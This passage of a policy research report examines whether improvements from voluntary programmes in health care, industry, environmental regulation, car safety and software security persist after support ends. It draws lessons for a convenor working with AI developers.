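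Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, an insurer, also paid hospitals extra in the first year if they submitted at least 90% of the infection data. In later years the payment depended on how the whole state's infection rate compared with a national average. Pronovost and colleagues could not tell how much the payments or the meetings had contributed.

Michigan therefore shows that gains can last for ten years when a local body takes over from the original funder and keeps the measurements going, but not what happens when a convenor leaves. Thirteen units that left the programme when the hospital association began to charge a fee could have provided a better test. Their infection rates had been similar to those of the other units until then, but they stopped supplying data when they left, so nobody knows whether their rates went back up.

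A background trend accounts for some of the improvement. *Preventing bloodstream infections* (2011) cites federal data suggesting that catheter infections in American intensive-care units fell by 63% between 2001 and 2009. The Michigan programme had spread to 45 states, so it may have caused some of the national fall. *Explaining Matching Michigan* points out that the original study had no comparison group and so could not establish that the programme caused the fall in Michigan. Later research with comparison groups suggests that the effect was probably real. A randomised trial outside Michigan found that hospitals using the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend. In Michigan, deaths in hospital fell more than in the surrounding region, although deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more.

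A more recent collaborative on cardiac arrest in children's heart units also suggests that continued effort matters. The 18-month project had cut cardiac arrests by 30%. *Sustained Performance of Cardiac Arrest Prevention in Pediatric Cardiac Intensive Care Units* found that the rate at 17 hospitals did not change significantly over the next two years. But children at hospitals that had become less engaged in the work were more likely to have a cardiac arrest than those at other hospitals. The drop in engagement may have caused the worse results, or another problem, such as a shortage of nurses, may have caused both.

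*Sustaining reductions in central line-associated bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (PSNet, 2017) credits Michigan's ten-year results to training and continuing support, and advises policymakers to use these methods instead of paying hospitals for performance. The advice may be sound, but Michigan's results are weak evidence for it because its hospitals also received payments from an insurer.

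### Organ donation, from collaborative to closure

In 2003 the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, launched the government-run Organ Donation Breakthrough Collaborative, which brought together large hospitals and organ procurement organisations, the regional bodies that arrange donations. According to the Alliance, which grew out of the collaborative, the goal was for 75% of eligible donors to become actual donors, far above the national average at the time.

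The Alliance reports that the number of donors rose 22.5% between October 2003 and September 2006, or about 7% a year. Over the same length of time before the programme, it rose 5.5%, or about 1.8% a year. By the end of the period, the country had 16% more donors than it would have had if the earlier growth had continued. The number of hospitals that met the 75% goal rose from 55 in 2003 to 392 in 2007.

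These figures come from a successor organisation that has a reason to present them favourably, and they compare the country only with its own past. Howard, Siminoff and colleagues designed a stronger test, comparing 95 participating hospitals with 125 others. But their study ended with the programme's first phase in August 2004, so it could not show whether an early effect lasted. Hospitals outside the programme may also have copied its methods, as the evaluators of the Partnership for Patients later noted.

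The rapid growth did not continue. The United States had roughly 8,000 deceased donors in both 2006 and 2012. Hospitals and procurement organisations had kept their gains but not added to them, and whether that counts as success depends on the comparison. At the earlier rate of 1.8% a year, donation would have taken more than 11 years to rise by 22.5%, so in 2012 the country was probably still ahead of where that trend would have put it. If nothing else had changed, the trend would have reached the same level by about 2015, and the collaborative would have brought the increase forward by several years without raising the eventual level.

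The government later turned to binding rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* describes recent changes to law and regulation that emphasise donation and transplantation rates as measures of a procurement organisation's performance. An organisation that performs badly can now lose its licence to operate.

In September 2025, 22 years after the collaborative began, officials announced that they would close the organ procurement organisation serving Miami. It would be the first that the federal government had ever decertified, according to WIND's *Trump administration to close Miami organ donation group it calls 'failing'*. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS reforms organ procurement* reports that the organisation said it would not appeal. For most of those 22 years, procurement organisations could reasonably have believed that the government would never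 close one, and the economic models of voluntary programmes suggest that a threat has little effect when its targets don't expect it to be carried out.

American hospitals performed more than 48,000 transplants in 2024, a record. Too much else changed in those two decades to credit the old collaborative or the new rules with this based on timing alone.

Performance rules, like numerical goals set by a collaborative, can also encourage organisations to improve their numbers by improper means. WIND mentions complaints that another procurement organisation was too slow to stop preparing for donation when patients showed signs of life, and says that some people removed themselves from donor registers as a result. WIND does not attribute this to the performance measures. Still, a government that judges organisations by the number of organs they obtain needs a separate check on how they obtain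 them.

Collaboratives were still useful after rules were introduced. The national network that runs the transplant system under federal contract describes a new project based on the Breakthrough Series model (OPTN, 2022). The project was for procurement organisations that wanted to recover organs from more donors whose hearts had stopped. This practice already existed across the country but could be expanded.

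### When British doctors lost their quality payments

Collaboratives mostly offer advice and peer support, but the British government also tried paying directly for good practice. From 2004, general practices received money for meeting targets such as checking patients' blood pressure or advising them about their diet. In 2014 the government ended the payments for some of these targets in England, although doctors could still do the work and record it.

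*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 measures that had lost their payments with six that had kept them. Recorded quality fell immediately on all 12 and hardly changed on the other six. The same medical practices were responsible for both sets, so a general decline in how they were run cannot explain the difference.

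This is a much worse outcome than in Sweden, where most of the gains held after the support ended. The Swedish hospitals lost their meetings and advisers, but they could still see their own results, and the health service still paid for the drugs. The English practices lost a yearly payment for doing the same task. In Bihar, where performance also declined, the hospitals lost doctors. These cases suggest that organisations can manage without a convenor's teaching more easily than without resources for recurring work. But the programmes were few and in very different countries, so the pattern could have other causes.

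The English result may also look worse than it was. Doctors have to record advice to exercise by hand, and they have less reason to do so when they aren't paid for it. Recorded advice could therefore fall sharply even if doctors kept giving it. But laboratory test results usually enter the record automatically, so if recorded tests fall, doctors are almost certainly ordering fewer of them.

Minchin and colleagues found that records of advice fell much more than records of testing, though both declined. They concluded that part of the fall was probably a change in paperwork, but that the fall in testing also pointed to a real change in care. Nobody can tell from the records exactly how much each contributed. The decline in testing might be a rough guide to how much less advice doctors gave, but only if they treated the two tasks alike, and a busy doctor might well be quicker to skip the conversation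 than the blood test.

While they were being paid, practices may also have recorded some advice that doctors never gave, or gave only in a hurried sentence at the end of an appointment. If so, part of the fall happened because the records became more accurate, and the original gain was smaller than it looked. Researchers could have helped settle this by asking patients, before and after the payments stopped, what their doctors had told them.

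A convenor working with AI developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing its measures carefully. A form on which a developer declares that it has tested a model is like the recorded advice, because the developer could submit it without testing or stop submitting it while still testing. Logs that the testing software produces automatically are more like the laboratory results. If the convenor arranged access to these logs before the programme began and kept it after the programme ended, a fall in the figures would be much easier to interpret.

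## Government programmes in industry: the long record

Few of the follow-ups in health care lasted more than two or three years. Industry has longer records because companies keep accounts, and in some countries report their pollution, whether or not anyone is evaluating a programme. Economists have used these records to follow participants in two American management programmes for ten and fifteen years, and participants in a pollution programme for eighteen years after it closed.

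None of the three programmes was a full collaborative. The management programmes mostly taught each firm separately, and the pollution programme set targets but did little teaching. In each case, though, a government chose what to improve, helped or encouraged companies to improve it, and then withdrew.

### Training supervisors for the war

In August 1940, after the fall of France, the US government set up Training Within Industry to help companies with war contracts produce more with inexperienced workers. It offered three short courses. Job Instructions taught supervisors to train new workers, set standard procedures and keep machines and workplaces safe. Job Relations covered motivating workers and settling disputes, and Job Methods covered improving how a job was done. Each course had five two-hour meetings for at most ten people, who spent much of the time applying the lessons to their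 own work.

The programme trained 1.75 million people and closed in September 1945 because the war had ended. That makes it a better test of durability than a programme that a government drops because it failed or renews because it is popular.

*The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2021) traced all 11,575 firms that applied. The firms were large, averaging 1,038 employees. The government had wanted to give every applicant all three courses, but only 6,056 received even one. The other 48% serve as the comparison group.

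Applicants that went untrained make a better comparison than companies that never applied, because they had shown the same interest in training. Bianchi and Giorcelli argue that luck largely decided which applicants missed out. Each instructor could teach only one course. Most were volunteers on loan from their employers and served in one small area for one round of applications before going back to their jobs. There were 364 areas and ten rounds, so a firm's training depended on which instructors happened to be available nearby. The study compares firms in the same county and industry that applied on the same day but belonged to different areas.

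For each year, Bianchi and Giorcelli compare how much the two groups had changed since the year before training. In the five years before training, sales and productivity followed the same path in both groups. Fifteen characteristics, including a firm's size, stock of goods and number of strikes, did not predict which firms would be trained.

Within a year of their first course, trained firms had sales 5.3% higher than untrained firms. The lead peaked at 21.7% in the eighth year and fell to 16% in the tenth. Their lead in productivity, which measures output after allowing for the labour, capital and materials used, grew from 6% to 27% over the same ten years. Most firms were trained between 1943 and 1945, so their tenth year came eight to ten years after the programme had closed.

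Higher sales do not prove that firms still used what they had learned. Surveys of the trained plants covered specific practices, but they relied on the plants' own reports and stopped in 1945. Company accounts cover a longer period. Firms that took Job Relations became more likely to spend money on staff training and bonuses, and had fewer strikes. Those that took Job Instructions spent more on maintaining machines and less on repairs and injuries. Firms that took Job Methods held less stock and introduced more products.

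The accounts show that firms changed only the practices their own course had covered. If the trained firms had simply been better run, they should have improved at everything, so this is good evidence that the courses made a difference. The changes lasted all ten years. Accounts are still an indirect measure, because they show that a firm spent money on training but not how its supervisors taught.

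Ten years after training began, 90% of trained firms had survived, compared with 64% of untrained ones. Such a large difference is hard to believe at face value for ten-hour courses, especially during a long economic boom. The study counts a firm as lost when it drops out of the sample, which might include some mergers. The two groups may also have differed in some unrecorded way.

Uneven survival could distort the other results too, because the main estimates use only firms that stayed active throughout. To check this, Bianchi and Giorcelli removed the top or bottom quarter of trained firms, ranked by their performance before training, and found similar effects. Lima, Moeller and colleagues tried different samples and statistical methods in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (2023), a comment on the version published in 2022. Every estimate remained significant and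 about as large. But the comment used the same data, so it could not rule out a hidden difference between the groups either.

### Why the training lasted

Managers' departures did surprisingly little harm. The share of top executives who left between the end of the training and 1955 ranged from 4% to 73% across firms, but the gains were only slightly smaller at the firms with the highest turnover. In the Indian textile plants, by contrast, a manager's departure was one of the two most common explanations for dropping a practice.

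The difference may be due to how many people knew the methods. Most of the American firms had hundreds of supervisors and managers to train, and the programme urged them to pass the lessons on to everyone else. Trained firms also grew after the war and hired more managers, whom they could teach. When an executive left, many people who knew the methods remained.

Bianchi and Giorcelli also tested whether one improvement makes the next one easier, which would explain why the gains kept growing. They found moderate support for this. Firms that took Job Relations along with another course had 9.6% fewer strikes than firms that took it alone, and those that combined Job Methods with another course introduced 6.8% more product lines. Job Instructions worked no better with another course than alone.

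Firms that trained early gained more than those that trained late. Bianchi and Giorcelli suggest this was because the early firms received more follow-up visits before the programme shut down. If that is right, a convenor should stop recruiting well before a collaborative ends, so that the last participants get as much help as the first.

### Suppliers learned, but neighbours did not

The records also name some of the applicants' suppliers and customers. Bianchi and Giorcelli found data on 1,816 of these firms, which became more productive after their trading partner received training and changed many of the same practices. Those whose partner had taken Job Relations, for example, had fewer strikes and were more likely to spend money on staff training. These changes were mostly smaller than those at the trained firms, and Job Instructions did not spread.

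Trained firms also began choosing larger and more productive companies to trade with, which alone could make their suppliers look better. But firms that were already suppliers or customers before the training improved too, so at least some of the effect was probably spillover.

Practices did not spread to other companies nearby. More than half of the firms with war contracts had never applied for the training. Bianchi and Giorcelli found that the number of trained companies in their area made no difference to these firms. The course materials stayed on sale after the war, but there is no evidence that firms that had turned down free training tried to teach themselves.

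This fits Cai and Szeidl's finding that competition slows the spread of valuable information. A company can get better parts by helping its supplier, but it has no such reason to help a rival. Frontier developers are rivals, so practices might spread more easily from a developer to its contractors and business customers than to other developers.

The methods had more success abroad. A private foundation took the courses to 27 countries, including Japan, where Job Methods became the main inspiration for Toyota's system of continuous improvement. American firms returned to training only in the late 1970s, when Japanese products threatened their position. A practice can therefore last in the organisations that learned it without becoming normal across their industry.

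### Italian managers in American factories

The second programme was part of the Marshall Plan, the American aid effort that helped rebuild Europe after the war. From 1952 to 1958, the US government paid for Italian managers to visit American firms and learn how they were run. It also offered Italian companies subsidised loans to buy modern American machines. Firms could apply for the visits, the loans or both.

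Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, compared participants with firms that had applied but lost their place through an unexpected budget cut. The programme was originally open to small and medium-sized manufacturers in five regions. In 1952, after firms had applied, the United States cut the funding, and only firms in one province of each region could take part.

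This design depends on the chosen provinces having the same prospects as the rest. If they had been about to boom anyway, the boom's effects would be mistaken for the programme's. Giorcelli checked for this in a 2016 draft by comparing firms that never applied. Those in the chosen provinces did no better than those in the excluded ones. A local boom should have helped these firms too, so the participants' success probably had another cause.

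Giorcelli's summary for Microeconomic Insights, *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, reports that productivity at firms that sent managers rose 15% within a year relative to comparison firms. The lead was still growing after 15 years, when it reached 49.3%. More than 90% of the firms adopted the American practices within three years and were still using them 15 years later. The practices included regular machine maintenance, safer working conditions and order tracking.

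| | Training Within Industry | Italian visits |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity lead within a year | 6% | 15% |
| Last measured lead | 27% after 10 years | 49.3% after 15 years |
| Survival, participants | 90% after 10 years | 90% after 15 years |
| Survival, comparison firms | 64% after 10 years | 68% after 15 years |
| Spillover to firms that did not apply | None found | Very little |

The two studies agree closely but are not fully independent. Giorcelli worked on both, and she notes in her 2016 draft that the visits taught the methods of Training Within Industry. The studies are good evidence that these methods can last, but weaker evidence about management advice in general.

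The machines helped less than the visits. Firms that received only machines became more productive for about ten years and then stopped gaining on the comparison firms. Giorcelli concludes in her summary that they were no better off in the long run, although their lead may have stopped growing without disappearing. Firms that received both machines and visits gained more than the sum of the two separate effects. Managers who have learned to look for waste can keep finding it after new equipment has aged.

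The practices may have lasted partly because the managers who learned them stayed. Fifteen years later, 88% of the managers who had made the trip still worked for the same firm. This may also explain why other firms learned so little, since few managers took their knowledge to a new employer. Giorcelli also suggests that other firms may not have known about the practices, or may have credited the participants' success to something else.

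A convenor may have to accept a trade-off when staff move often, because departures threaten a practice at the company that adopted it but can also bring it to a competitor.

### The 33/50 programme

Better management usually pays for itself, but some safety practices do not. In February 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its 33/50 programme, which asked companies to do something less obviously profitable than improve their management. It asked them to reduce their releases of 17 highly toxic chemicals, such as benzene, lead and mercury. The name came from its two national targets, a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995, both measured from 1988.

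The EPA first invited 600 companies and later more than 8,000, of which almost 1,200 joined. Participants set their own goals and faced no penalty for missing them. Nobody had to build a new system for measuring progress, because federal law already required many plants to report their toxic releases each year. The government published these reports as the Toxics Release Inventory.

EPA's *The 33/50 Program* claims that the programme beat its target. Companies reported nearly 1.5 billion pounds of the 17 chemicals in 1988, counting what they released and what they sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. By 1995 the total had fallen by 824 million pounds, or 55%.

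Many of these cuts were part of a background trend. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 report by Congress's auditors, examined the cuts up to that point and found that 40% had happened before the programme existed and that companies outside it had made 26%. These two groups may overlap, so the cuts that participants made after the programme began were between 34% and 60% of the total. Some of those might have happened anyway.

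Using 1988 as the starting point made this problem worse, because it gave the programme credit for three years of earlier progress. It also supports Lyon and Maxwell's view that large polluters wanted official recognition for cuts they were already making. Separately, governments were already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty to protect the ozone layer.

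*Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) cites another EPA claim, that participants reduced their releases by 51% and other companies by 38%. These figures must use a different definition from the 55% national reduction, since reductions of 51% and 38% cannot combine to make 55%. The programme may have caused the 13-percentage-point difference, or companies with easy cuts to make may have been more willing to join.

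Some researchers who examined individual plants found that releases fell significantly faster at participating plants, while others found that participation did not cause the decline. Their studies covered only the years up to 1995.

### Eighteen years after 33/50

Hoang and colleagues used the same public reports to follow manufacturing plants until 2013, starting with about 20,000. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared participating plants with others before and after 1991, controlling for inspections, local air quality and membership of the chemical industry's own environmental programme.

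Hoang and colleagues measured emissions on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages, which exaggerates the size of a cut. For example, they report a result of −0.33 as a 33% cut, but it means that emissions were 28% lower (1 − e^(−0.33) ≈ 0.28). The table gives the converted figures for their main method.

| Period | Cut in the 17 chemicals | Cut in other chemicals | Extra prevention steps per plant |
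|---|---|---|---|
| During the programme (1991–1995) | 22% | 10% | 0.6 |
| 1996–2004 | 28% | 23% | 0.1 |
| 2005–2013 | 24% | 44% | 0 |

All the cuts are measured relative to non-participants and to the years before the programme. The later cuts in the 17 chemicals are therefore not on top of the first 22%, although the paper's summary describes them as "additional". Participating plants were about as far ahead in 2013 as in 1995, and the differences between the three periods could easily be due to chance. The plants apparently kept their whole gain but made no further progress relative to other plants.

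The pattern is different in the last column, which counts steps that prevent pollution from the 17 chemicals at the source, such as changing a process or a raw material. Participants took more of these steps than other plants during the programme, but the difference had disappeared by the final period. Hoang and colleagues also cite research in which participants' environmental patents rose during the programme and fell after it closed.

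As Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts, lower emissions can outlast the effort that produced them, because a plant that has replaced a toxic solvent has no reason to bring it back. But the search for new improvements faded.

Participants also cut their use of chemicals that the programme never mentioned, which is harder to explain. Hoang and colleagues see this as a benefit of the programme, because a company that learns to prevent one kind of pollution can use the same skills on another. But this cut kept growing until it was much larger than the cut in the targeted chemicals, which makes it more likely that participants were cutting pollution for reasons unrelated to the programme. They may have been closing dirty plants, or responding to customers who cared about the environment.

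Other methods give very different estimates. Hoang and colleagues also compared plants by whether their owners were among the first 600 companies the EPA invited, which avoids comparing keen volunteers with the rest. This gives a cut of 49% during the programme and about 60% afterwards. (They report the later cuts as around 90%, again because they did not convert the figures.) But they say the EPA chose these companies from the top firms ranked by *Fortune* magazine, and famous companies may have faced more public pressure to clean up. A third method, which failed a statistical test of its assumptions, gives cuts of only 5% to 11%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

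The law requiring plants to publish their emissions every year predated the programme and still applied after it closed. A plant whose emissions rose would still have had to report the increase to its neighbours and the regulator. This requirement may explain much of the apparent durability of the programme's effects.

### Performance Track and the problem of rewarding the best

The EPA's next big voluntary programme, Performance Track, opened in 2000 and admitted individual facilities that already had good environmental records. Members ran an environmental management system and promised improvements beyond what the law required. In return, the EPA gave them public recognition, fewer routine inspections and some flexibility in applying its rules. The programme had more than 500 members when the Obama administration closed it in 2009.

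Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, who had studied Performance Track for years, concluded in a 2014 post-mortem that the EPA could not substantiate its claims about what the programme had achieved. Members did not clearly have better environmental records than similar facilities outside the programme. They stood out more for their willingness to deal with regulators and local communities. The agency's inspector general had reported in 2007 that most of the members it sampled had not met all their commitments.

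The selection problem here is more severe than in 33/50. A programme that admits organisations because they are already good has little room to improve them, and it has to keep defending its choices. A single member with a bad record embarrasses all the others. Coglianese and Nash attribute the closure more to such design weaknesses than to the change of president.

Only the government could provide the rewards, which were recognition and lighter inspections. These also ended when the programme closed, leaving members with no obvious reason to keep making new promises. They may have kept their management systems, which many industrial customers expect anyway. A convenor that recruits AI developers with an official badge should expect the badge to lose its value when the programme ends, and should use it to draw companies into work that has some other support.

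### Carmakers and automatic braking

In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all the new light vehicles they sold in the United States by September 2022. The system detects an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. The companies made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. The 20 carmakers together sold more than 99% of new cars in the country.

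The promise was easy to check because a car either has the system or doesn't, and the two bodies published each company's progress every year. In the 2017 count, four of the 20 companies had fitted it to more than half of their vehicles. By the end of 2020, ten had met the goal early, equipping at least 95% of their vehicles. The rest met it by the end of 2023.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to the promise. Braking systems were already spreading and getting cheaper before 2016, and the institute gave its best safety ratings only to cars that had them. Almost every carmaker signed, so too few were left to compare them with. But the companies were at least adopting technology that worked, since the institute's research had found that it cut rear-end crashes by about half.

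NHTSA argued in 2016 that the promise would make the system standard three years sooner than a rule could. Consumer groups, who had petitioned for a binding rule two months earlier, feared the promise would replace one. Both had a point, since the companies reached their goal before any rule existed, and the government did not require the system until after Congress told it to in 2021.

NHTSA issued the rule in 2024 and gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. The rule is much stricter than the promise. The original tests were at 12 and 25 miles per hour, while the rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. In January 2025 the carmakers' main trade association sued to stop it, calling parts of it unworkable.

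A promise that nearly every company can keep tends to set a standard that nearly all of them find tolerable. Such a promise can quickly bring lagging companies up to that standard, as it apparently did here. Raising the standard further took a rule, which some of the companies that had kept the promise resisted.

### A pledge for software companies

The closest case to AI is the Secure by Design pledge, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched in May 2024. It began with 68 software companies and had more than 250 by the end of that year. Each promised to work towards seven goals within a year of signing:

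- more use of multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password
- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of at least one common type
- more customers installing security updates
- a public policy that lets outsiders look for flaws and report them
- fuller public records of the flaws that companies find
- better means for customers to detect intrusions

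Companies had adopted these well-known practices unevenly, which is the situation a collaborative is meant for. But the pledge lacked two of a collaborative's main features. Companies chose their own measures, so nobody could add up or compare their results, and they received guidance but no coaching.

The goals also had no numerical targets, so a company could meet most of them with any measurable improvement. Companies that made progress were supposed to publish how, while those that did not were encouraged to tell CISA why. The public record was therefore bound to contain more successes than failures, like the published studies of health collaboratives.

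Rogers's theory would predict quick progress on the goals outsiders can see, such as publishing a policy on flaw reports or asking users for a second proof of identity, and much slower progress on removing a type of flaw from a product's code.

The pledge also depended on a small team. The two officials most closely associated with it, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left CISA in April 2025. A pledge can stay on a website for years without anyone asking the signatories what they have done, making it hard to tell whether the programme is still running. If the pledge had a stated end date, the convenor would at least have to report on the results.

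The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of digital products sold in Europe to do some of what the pledge covered, including fixing flaws and providing security updates. Most of the act's duties apply from December 2027. Companies that had already met the pledge's goals would find it easier to comply.

### A safety team with no end date

American aviation took a different approach by keeping its programme going. In the late 1990s, the Federal Aviation Administration, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies accident data, agrees on safety improvements and tracks whether its members carry them out. Its first goal was to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and by its own account it achieved 83%. It then set a new goal of halving the remaining risk by 2025. There is no comparison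 group, and flying was becoming safer in many other countries, so the team cannot claim credit for the whole improvement. But because the team continued, its members kept their meetings and shared data, and could add newly discovered hazards to the agenda straight away. This arrangement requires continued funding and attendance.

### Rules, buyers and profits

These programmes ended, or left companies to themselves, in very different circumstances. The table lists what most plausibly kept each practice going.

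| Programme | What lasted | Most likely support |
|---|---|---|
| Training Within Industry | Practices and gains, for ten years | Profit |
| Italian visits | Practices and gains, for 15 years | Profit |
| 33/50 | Lower emissions, but not the search for new cuts | Changes built into plants, and a reporting law |
| Performance Track | Unknown | Rewards that ended with the programme |
| Automatic braking | The system, on nearly all new cars | Buyers and safety ratings, then a rule |
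| Secure by Design | Too early to tell | Buyers for the visible goals, and a European law |

Profit is the motive with the best evidence. Both management studies have good comparison groups and long follow-ups, and the practices lasted in both without anyone checking. But profit also gave participants a reason not to share what they knew with rivals, and the practices hardly spread. A convenor can rely on profit only for practices that save a company money or trouble, and may have to teach every company directly.

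Buyers can support a practice only if they can see it or somebody rates it for them. Few drivers could have judged a braking system, so they relied largely on the insurers' tests. Those tests also set the standard companies aimed for, which remained modest until the rule raised it.

A rule can require reporting rather than the practice itself. The reporting law behind 33/50 required plants to disclose their emissions but not to reduce them. Requiring companies to keep reporting may be politically easier than requiring them to keep improving, and it also gives evaluators their data.

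Some practices have none of these supports. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs money and delays a product, and customers cannot easily tell whether a developer did it well. Under the theory of regulatory threat, companies might continue such work for as long as they expect a law. If they expect no law, the closest precedent in this record is the prevention work under 33/50, which companies did while the government was asking for it and had largely given up within a decade.

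## Interviews and case studies: why some organisations keep the practices

Company accounts and pollution reports can show that a practice lasted, but they rarely show who kept it going or how. Researchers have tried to find out by visiting hospitals and asking the staff. The answers are more specific than the statistics but less reliable, because people remember selectively and researchers mostly visit hospitals that did well.

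### English wards ten years later

The study covering the longest period is of Productive Ward, a programme that the English health service launched nationally in 2008 to give nurses more time with patients. The programme, which cost the government £50 million, gave wards a kit of modules on subjects such as storage, mealtimes and shift handovers. It was not a full collaborative, because wards mostly worked through the kit on their own.

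In *Exploring the sustainability of quality improvement interventions in healthcare organisations*, Robert, Sarre and colleagues (2019) studied six hospitals in 2017 and 2018, up to ten years after the hospitals had adopted the programme. They interviewed 88 people, from ward staff to senior managers, and inspected two randomly chosen wards in each hospital.

The new storage systems had lasted well, perhaps because a tidy storeroom saves nurses time every day. The researchers also looked for 18 working routines. They found seven, such as taking meal orders outside mealtimes, on all 12 wards, and three, including written standard procedures, on none. Many wards still had a board showing their safety results, but the boards took up nurses' time every week, the figures were often out of date, and staff seldom seemed to discuss them. The boards had become a form of symbolic adoption, probably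 without anyone intending it.

Hospitals that adopted the programme early generally kept more of it. Three of them started in 2007 or 2008 with government money, expert training and a network of other users. The last hospital started in 2011, after all of that had ended. Its managers told wards which modules to use, and the programme's facilitators did much of the work themselves. By 2017 its wards were making only superficial use of what remained.

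This resembles the theory that late adopters copy a practice for show, but the late hospital also had less help. No single explanation, including timing, fits all six hospitals. One hospital started in 2008 with outside funding, trained only its ward managers, and ended up much like the late one. Another had no outside funding and involved few junior staff, yet it offered improvement training to everyone and used its data.

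Monthly progress checks did not keep the work going at two hospitals, one of which had planned from the start for the programme to last. Active work stopped at both soon after the initial period, because one got a new senior management team and the other moved to a new building. More generally, Robert and colleagues found that work ended quickly once ward staff realised that nobody in the hospital was paying attention.

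### How Dutch surgical teams held on

Between 2006 and 2009, 33 Dutch hospitals joined a collaborative that taught staff to get patients eating, drinking and walking soon after bowel surgery. For *Identification of promising strategies to sustain improvements in hospital practice* (2014), Ament, Gillissen and colleagues interviewed 18 staff from ten of these hospitals three to six years later. Most of them had helped to introduce the programme.

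The staff described seven methods of keeping the programme going:

- checking their own results and discussing them
- short refresher courses
- reminders, such as a checklist in each patient's file
- grouping these patients in one part of the hospital
- reorganising care, for example by planning a patient's discharge earlier
- written agreements that made particular people responsible for particular tasks
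- a coordinator for the whole programme

The researchers recorded which methods each hospital used and how closely its staff followed the programme. Combining the two gives these averages:

| Methods in use | Hospitals | Programme followed, at the end | Three to six years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 82% | 66% |
| Three | 3 | 76% | 63% |
| Four or five | 4 | 68% | 70% |

Only the hospitals that used four or five methods maintained their adherence to the programme. Two methods stand out, checking their own results and agreeing who was responsible for what. Four hospitals checked their results, including all three where adherence improved. Adherence fell by no more than seven points in five of the six hospitals that had agreed on responsibilities, and by at least 12 points in all four that had not.

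However, the hospitals with the most methods had also started lowest, and all three groups finished within seven points of one another. A hospital with an exceptionally good year usually does less well later, whatever its staff do. The methods may have prevented a decline, or these hospitals may have been less likely to decline because they started lower. The interviewers also showed staff their hospital's results before asking questions, which could have encouraged people at the successful hospitals to credit whatever they were doing.

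Patients still recovered about as quickly as before, typically in three days, but at seven of the ten hospitals they stayed in hospital longer. This may be partly because patients had become older and sicker. Staff also blamed poor discharge planning, which the original collaborative had not covered.

The interviews show that responsibility for a programme can easily lapse. At one hospital, the task of looking after it in the operating theatre passed from an anaesthetist to an assistant, who then left to train for another job. The surgeon thought someone was probably still doing the work on the ward, but admitted he had not checked. Elsewhere, a shortage of beds meant that patients went to wards whose nurses had never learned the programme. Some hospitals responded by training staff on those wards too, and one repeated its training for each new group of junior doctors.

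### From personal effort to routine

A named person may be needed most in the first year. Brewster, Curry and colleagues (2015), in *Integrating new practices*, studied an American collaborative that ran from 2009 to 2013 and tried to reduce the number of patients who soon had to return to hospital. In 2014 the researchers interviewed 90 people, 82 of them staff at ten participating hospitals. They deliberately included three hospitals where readmissions had risen.

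Wherever a practice had become routine, staff described one person or a small group who had kept it in place for up to a year by watching, reminding people and solving small problems. One quality manager attended every bedside planning meeting for six months, then made random checks for another three. At another hospital, a doctor complained that patients' televisions stayed on during the rounds, so the organisers assigned someone to turn them off.

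After that, something else had to take over, and what worked depended on the practice:

- **Staff found it rewarding.** Nurses who telephoned patients after discharge saw that the calls helped people, and came to regard them as part of good nursing.
- **Staff saw no benefit to themselves, and the task was complex.** Hospitals wrote the practice into performance standards. They did this for booking follow-up appointments before patients went home.
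- **Staff saw no benefit to themselves, and the task was simple.** Hospitals automated it, as they did with flu and pneumonia vaccinations.

This suggests that a convenor can lower a practice's dropout rate by finding a suitable replacement for the personal effort that sustains it at first. It also suggests that most collaboratives end too early. If hospitals need nine or ten months to put a practice in place, as in the English surgical trial, and someone must then keep it going for up to another year, the whole process could take almost two years.

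### Who pays and who sees the results

Some programmes avoid the problem by continuing indefinitely. In Michigan, a group of state-wide collaboratives has worked for many years on surgery, cancer care and other specialties. They are separate from the state's intensive-care programme but have the same funder, the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. McGowan, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What are the features of high-performing quality improvement collaboratives?*, interviewed 38 people while the programme was running, including clinicians and managers from ten collaboratives and staff of the insurer.

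The insurer pays but does not control the data. Coordinating centres at the University of Michigan help hospitals collect their results, adjust them for how ill the patients were, and send back comparisons. The insurer may not see results that identify individual performers. Members may not use the data for commercial advantage, for example by advertising that they outperform another hospital.

Interviewees said that these rules helped them to trust one another, and that the centres took over much of the tedious work, leaving hospital staff free to change their practice. The centres look for surgeons or hospitals with unusually good results, find out what they do differently, and help others to copy it, rather than teaching a single improvement method.

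Members could still be embarrassed in front of colleagues they trusted. A nurse described meetings at which the leader asked a doctor, in front of everyone, to explain a poor infection rate. Rivalry seems to have been useful as long as it stayed within the profession and did not affect anyone's income.

The programme's success is fairly well supported. From 2005 to 2009, for example, complications fell faster in its general surgery collaborative than in a national improvement programme. The reasons are less certain. McGowan and colleagues did not compare the programme with one that had failed, and some of them worked at its host university. Steady funding might have produced good results even with different rules. Because the insurer never withdrew, the interviews cannot show whether hospitals would keep the practices without the insurer.

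### Rivals in stroke care

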